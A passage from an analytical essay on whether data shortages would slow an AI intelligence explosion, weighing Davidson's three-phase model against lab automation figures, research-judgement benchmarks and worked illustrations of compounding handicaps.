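where h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The two numbers in the brackets are for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. For a drug that cuts deaths by a fifth, h is 0.8 and the trial needs about 840 deaths. Around 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. A trial with 10,000 of them, half on the drug, would have about 180 deaths a year and take between four and five years. With 50,000 people it would take about a year.

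This assumes the drug works immediately. If it prevents damage that builds up from the age of 30, a trial on 70-year-olds won't show the benefit, however many people take part. Researchers could use a faster sign of ageing instead, such as changes in the blood, but somebody first has to show that the sign predicts how long people live. Trials on mice are faster because mice live only two or three years, but many drugs that help mice do nothing for people. Experiments that build on each other's results also have to run one after another, so five one-year trials take five years, no matter how many laboratories are available.

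Human researchers also have to wait for the results of long experiments. A shortage of these experiments would delay cures, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from becoming a better drug researcher than any person, since the best human researchers also learned without 60-year trials. Similarly, a model can't practise running a company for decades in a data centre, but few human chief executives have done it more than once.

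## Whether a data shortage would slow the step from human-level AI to superintelligence

Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in every job assumes that AI can learn as efficiently as a person, so AI companies would first have to automate AI research, which takes place mostly on their own computers. The automated researchers would invent a learning method that needs little data, and AI systems would use it to learn other jobs. Today's shortage of data about nursing or law would then matter much less.

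In the Forethought essay, Davidson divides this route into three phases:

1. Scaling. Developers carry on much as they do now until AI systems match people at AI research.
2. Software intelligence explosion. AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace, without much more hardware.
3. Broad deployment. AI systems learn thousands of particular jobs from data about those jobs.

The second phase would produce AI that is far better than people at AI research. It would not yet be superintelligence, because it might still know little about how a hospital or a shipping company runs. A delay in any phase would therefore delay superintelligence.

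Davidson thinks missing data could significantly delay the first phase, and he expects it to slow the second phase but not stop it. He guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

### How far companies have automated AI research

Davidson counts the explosion as starting when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, using no AI developed after 2020. Because AI systems and people have different strengths, he guesses that together they might then make ten times as much progress as the people alone.

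AI companies publish measures that are easier to collect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete a research task without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

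Agents' success depends a lot on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)). A shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the lower figure, since programming has one of the fullest written records of any kind of work.

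OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. For example, if agents succeed at 40% of easy tasks and 6% of hard ones, their overall success rate is 23% when researchers delegate equal numbers of each. If researchers learn to delegate only the easy tasks, the rate rises to 40% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which could lower the rate.

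Anthropic estimates the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method, and The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

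These figures don't show how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Gains on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

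### Research judgement

Davidson expects research judgement to be one of the harder skills to automate, because there is plenty of data on code and much less on how good researchers choose what to try. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and make most of the choices about which ideas to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about their agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

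One part of research judgement is choosing and interpreting experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. It recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power for its experiments counts as twice as good. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

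The best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At this rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, but the uncertainty is very large. The interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, or about 130-fold to 5-fold growth a year. The models' final scores on the problems show no such break in the trend.

Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill, and models seem to be worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, luck could move a score by about 10 points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.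 Newer models may do better, and the researchers' preferences don't prove which proposals would have worked.

The two results fit the idea that models learn best where they can check outcomes quickly. An experiment on a small model can produce a measurement within hours, while the value of a research direction may take a year to become clear. But the tests also differ in many other ways, including the field and the models tested, so the evidence is only suggestive.

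AI companies are unusually well placed to produce the missing data for AI research, because it is their own work. If a model does part of it badly, they can study the failure, pay their own experts for demonstrations and build an environment where the model can practise. Everyday use of their agents also produces a large record of attempts. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Success isn't guaranteed, though. Meta could not sustain its programme for recording its own staff, and Davidson accepts that companies may have to cover AI research one part at a time if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly.

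### When people can no longer supply better examples

Much of today's best training data comes from skilled people. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, and Mechanize turns existing software into exercises in which a model has to rebuild it. The human-quality ceiling is Davidson's term for the best quality that developers can easily get from people and the things they have made. To get past this ceiling, AI systems have to create better examples than any they trained on.

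One way to improve a model without more human data is to let it think for much longer than usual, then train it to reach the same answer quickly. The improved model then thinks for a long time about harder problems, and the process repeats. AlphaZero used search in this way to improve at chess, but its training also used the exact result of every game to correct its errors. In a field where answers can't be reliably checked, thinking longer might only produce a more elaborate version of the same mistake.

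Davidson expects the ceiling to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. In mathematics, models have already passed the ceiling by producing proofs that no person had found. He adds that training data in many areas have been close to human quality for some time, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

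Some evidence suggests that AI progress has not slowed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends for four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These models gained much of their ability by practicing on problems where their answers were checked, so the result is weaker evidence about fields where checking is slow or unreliable.

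### New techniques without a literature

Davidson is also concerned about what happens when AI systems invent techniques that no person has written about. He expects the first systems that match people at AI research to be faster and far more numerous than people, but to still need more data to learn anything new. They would understand the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. A new technique of similar importance would have no such material for them to learn from.

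An AI system could therefore match people on techniques it inherited but do worse than them on techniques it invented. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. He compares it with general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917. Adding the AI's own paper on a new technique to the next model's training data would help only a little, since one paper can't replace millions of varied examples. The AI would have to write those examples too, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people.

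AI companies could also avoid techniques that are hard to teach to their models, but that would leave them with fewer good ideas to choose from. Either way, progress would be slower than if every new idea came with many explanations.

The experiments on learning from prompts suggest that extra computing can make up for at least part of this disadvantage. Fine-tuning Gemini on new facts worked much better when Lampinen's team added inferences the model had drawn from those facts. Most new techniques in AI also combine parts that models already know well, such as probabilities and matrix multiplication. The disadvantage would be greatest for a technique unlike any before it. Davidson expects it to disappear once somebody finds a learning method that needs about as little data as people do, but he doesn't expect that until late in the intelligence explosion.

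He doesn't expect the quantity of data to fall short in this phase. Researchers can use the same text in every experiment, and better software by definition achieves the same ability with less computation and data.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson mainly argues that data problems make each step of the intelligence explosion harder by about the same proportion. If every step takes 50% longer, so does the whole explosion, but each step is still shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

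The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the first step from one level of AI to the next takes 12 months and every later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The steps then take 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, and so on, and however many there are, the total never exceeds

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If a constant handicap makes every step 1.5 times as long, the limit is 60 months. The table compares this with other kinds of handicap.

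| Handicap | First four steps, in months | First ten steps together | Limit for any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 39 months | 40 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2 | 58 months | 60 months |
| The same, but only from the third step | 12, 8.4, 8.8, 6.2 | 48 months | 50 months |
| Handicap grows 1.2-fold with each step | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1 | 62 months | 75 months |
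| Handicap grows 1.5-fold with each step | 12, 12.6, 13.2, 13.9 | 151 months | None |
| Every step takes 3 months longer | 15, 11.4, 8.9, 7.1 | 69 months | None |

Davidson is right about a constant handicap. In the third row, the handicap starts partway through, as it would when AI passes the human-quality ceiling, and progress slows briefly before speeding up again. But if the handicap grows 1.5-fold with each step, the factor of 0.7 becomes 1.05, so each step takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. In this example, acceleration fails if the handicap grows by more than about 43% per step, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.43.

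A data handicap might grow because each generation of techniques would be further from anything people have written, and fewer people would be able to check the work. Imperfect verifiers also do more harm as tasks get harder. But better learning methods would shrink the handicap, and finding them is one of the main aims of the research. Growth of 43% at every step seems like a lot when the AI systems are also improving, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

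The last row shows a different problem, a fixed wait. If every step requires waiting three months for real-world results, no step can take less than three months, however clever the researchers are. The wait is short for most AI research because experiments run on computers. It matters more if researchers have to test a new learning method on slow tasks outside the data centre.

### Better methods or better data

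Davidson's estimate of the delay also depends on where past progress came from. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually extend the trend in software progress, which Epoch AI defines as a fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If much of that progress came from people supplying better data, the trend may not continue once they can't improve the data further.

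An essay in Epoch's newsletter estimates that software progress makes training around 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models have fairly similar designs, so the essay considers explanations other than design changes.

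Better data is one way to train models with less computing. The AI researcher Beren Millidge says developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. The savings can be very large. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability and took only 3% of the computing to train. But BERT had to be trained first, and the 3% excludes that computing. The method therefore explains how small copies can be trained with little computing better than it explains progress by the best models. Some studies that tried to exclude such copies and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

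The other explanation is that a few methods help more as models get larger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an older kind of network, the LSTM. In a small training run of 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and in a run 30 times as large it was 26 times as efficient. If the trend held up to 10²³ operations, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the Transformer and from the better balance between model size and data that DeepMind found in 2022. The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ operations, so most of that gain is extrapolated.

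*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that three improvements that work at any size together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient, while methods that need a lot of computing have brought gains of 10 to 50 times or more. The study treated data as fixed, so it can't show how much improvements in data contributed.

Epoch's essay concludes that both explanations matter but neither fully accounts for the numbers. Better data seem to explain recent progress more easily, because models improved during a year when the computing used to train them grew little.

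In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that in his company's experience, algorithmic progress has been the main source of new capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, though according to a reply, the largest models may have used more. By the usual rule, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens, half of what Qwen3 was trained on. Anthropic's recent gains therefore probably did not come from a huge increase in training text.

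They may still have come from better text or better practice tasks. Researchers often count improvements in data as algorithmic progress, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show that methods mattered more. He also published a curve showing how Anthropic's pretraining loss has fallen over time, but pretraining loss leaves out everything models learn through reinforcement learning, where much of the new spending on data goes.

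A second illustration shows why the split matters. Suppose data supplied a share q of past software progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, so that if half of a 10-fold gain came from data, methods alone gave a gain of √10, or about 3.2. If methods keep improving at the old speed and data improve at only a fraction v of it, then the same progress takes longer by a factor of

1 / [(1 − q) + q · v]

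| Share of past progress from data | Data improve at half speed | At a quarter speed | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 10 |

If better methods produced at least half of past progress, the delay stays within Davidson's factor of two even if data stop improving. If better data produced 80% or more, his estimate holds only if AI systems can keep improving data at a reasonable speed. The calculation does not account for the possibility that researchers could switch their effort from data to methods, which would reduce the delay.

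A large role for data could also make an intelligence explosion easier. According to Epoch's essay, better data may need less extra computing than methods that only work in very large training runs. If AI systems can build ever better practice environments on their own, they might improve quickly with the computers they already have. So the share of past progress that came from data matters less than how well AI can produce good data without people. AI already does this very well in mathematics, but the evidence for most other subjects is much weaker.

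### Whether there would be an explosion to slow down

Davidson's estimate concerns how much a data shortage would slow an explosion, and it takes for granted that software progress would otherwise accelerate. Many models of the question use a number called r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement in AI researchers then brings more than enough new progress to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

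Methods that help more in larger training runs can make r look too high. Companies have been enlarging their runs, which raises the measured benefit of methods they already had, but hardware would stay nearly fixed during a software explosion. According to Epoch's essay, this will probably be a strong limit, and the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in one year is around 15%.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the error is probably small if companies measure their progress every few months to a year. In his hypothetical example, a company's new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the previous year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the new model had used only the previous year's 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold.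 This correction lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, which could still matter if r is only slightly above 1. Companies don't publish these measurements, so outsiders can't tell how large the correction is, and Davidson asks companies to publish them.

He treats this as a shortage of computing power rather than of data. If that shortage stops the intelligence explosion, AI would still improve, but the efficient learning method his route depends on might take much longer to develop.

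### Judging a learning method inside a data centre

The second phase also has to produce a learning method that works outside AI research, and Davidson lists several ways this could happen. Developers could improve the training of new models from scratch, though he is unsure whether this will become as efficient as human learning, because it is unclear how much its efficiency has improved so far. He is more hopeful about learning from the prompt, especially if models can keep notes in an internal form richer than words. Developers could also use synthetic data to get more out of a small amount of real experience, and AI systems could search for completely new approaches.

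He expects the resulting learning method to transfer widely, because learning methods generally do. Developers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people have used it to master string theory. Unlike evolution, AI companies could also aim for transfer deliberately. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, test whether it also works for learning a large online game, specialised accounting software or an outdated government computer system, and keep adjusting it until it does.

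Reed doubts that automated researchers can find better learning methods without varied real problems to test them on. He argues that if researchers in a data centre have two methods and only their own tests, they can't tell which one would learn better in the world, whereas evolution had real problems to select on. He also doubts that the industry has a good record of making models learn from less data, since much of the apparent improvement came from better data.

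The human example supports both sides. Humans learn in a way that works far beyond the problems that shaped it, but those problems included other people, physical objects and a constant risk of death, which are hard to reproduce in software.

A method can also transfer to a new field without being efficient there. The Transformer works for robots, but training them still takes enormous numbers of demonstrations. EfficientZero V2 learned most of its Atari games quickly but failed at the one that required long exploration. Davidson's argument depends on the efficiency transferring too, and his examples are weaker evidence for that than for the transfer of methods.

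The smaller the improvement a company is looking for, the more real tasks it needs for its tests. Suppose the old method succeeds at 60% of new tasks and the new one at 70%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would have to try each method on about 470 tasks. If the new method raised success from 30% to 80%, about 16 tasks per method would be enough. Reed's objection is therefore strongest against small refinements. A method that learned as quickly as a person would stand out after a few trials, provided the tasks were varied enough.

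AI companies can find some of those tasks in their own work. They keep accounts, hire people and negotiate contracts, and their customers bring them many more tasks. The data centre is therefore less isolated than Reed assumes, but he is still partly right, because the research would depend on contact with the outside world. That dependence would cause little delay for tasks that give a clear result within days. A company could find out in a week whether a new method learns bookkeeping from a few examples, but it would need years to find out whether the same method can learn to run a business.
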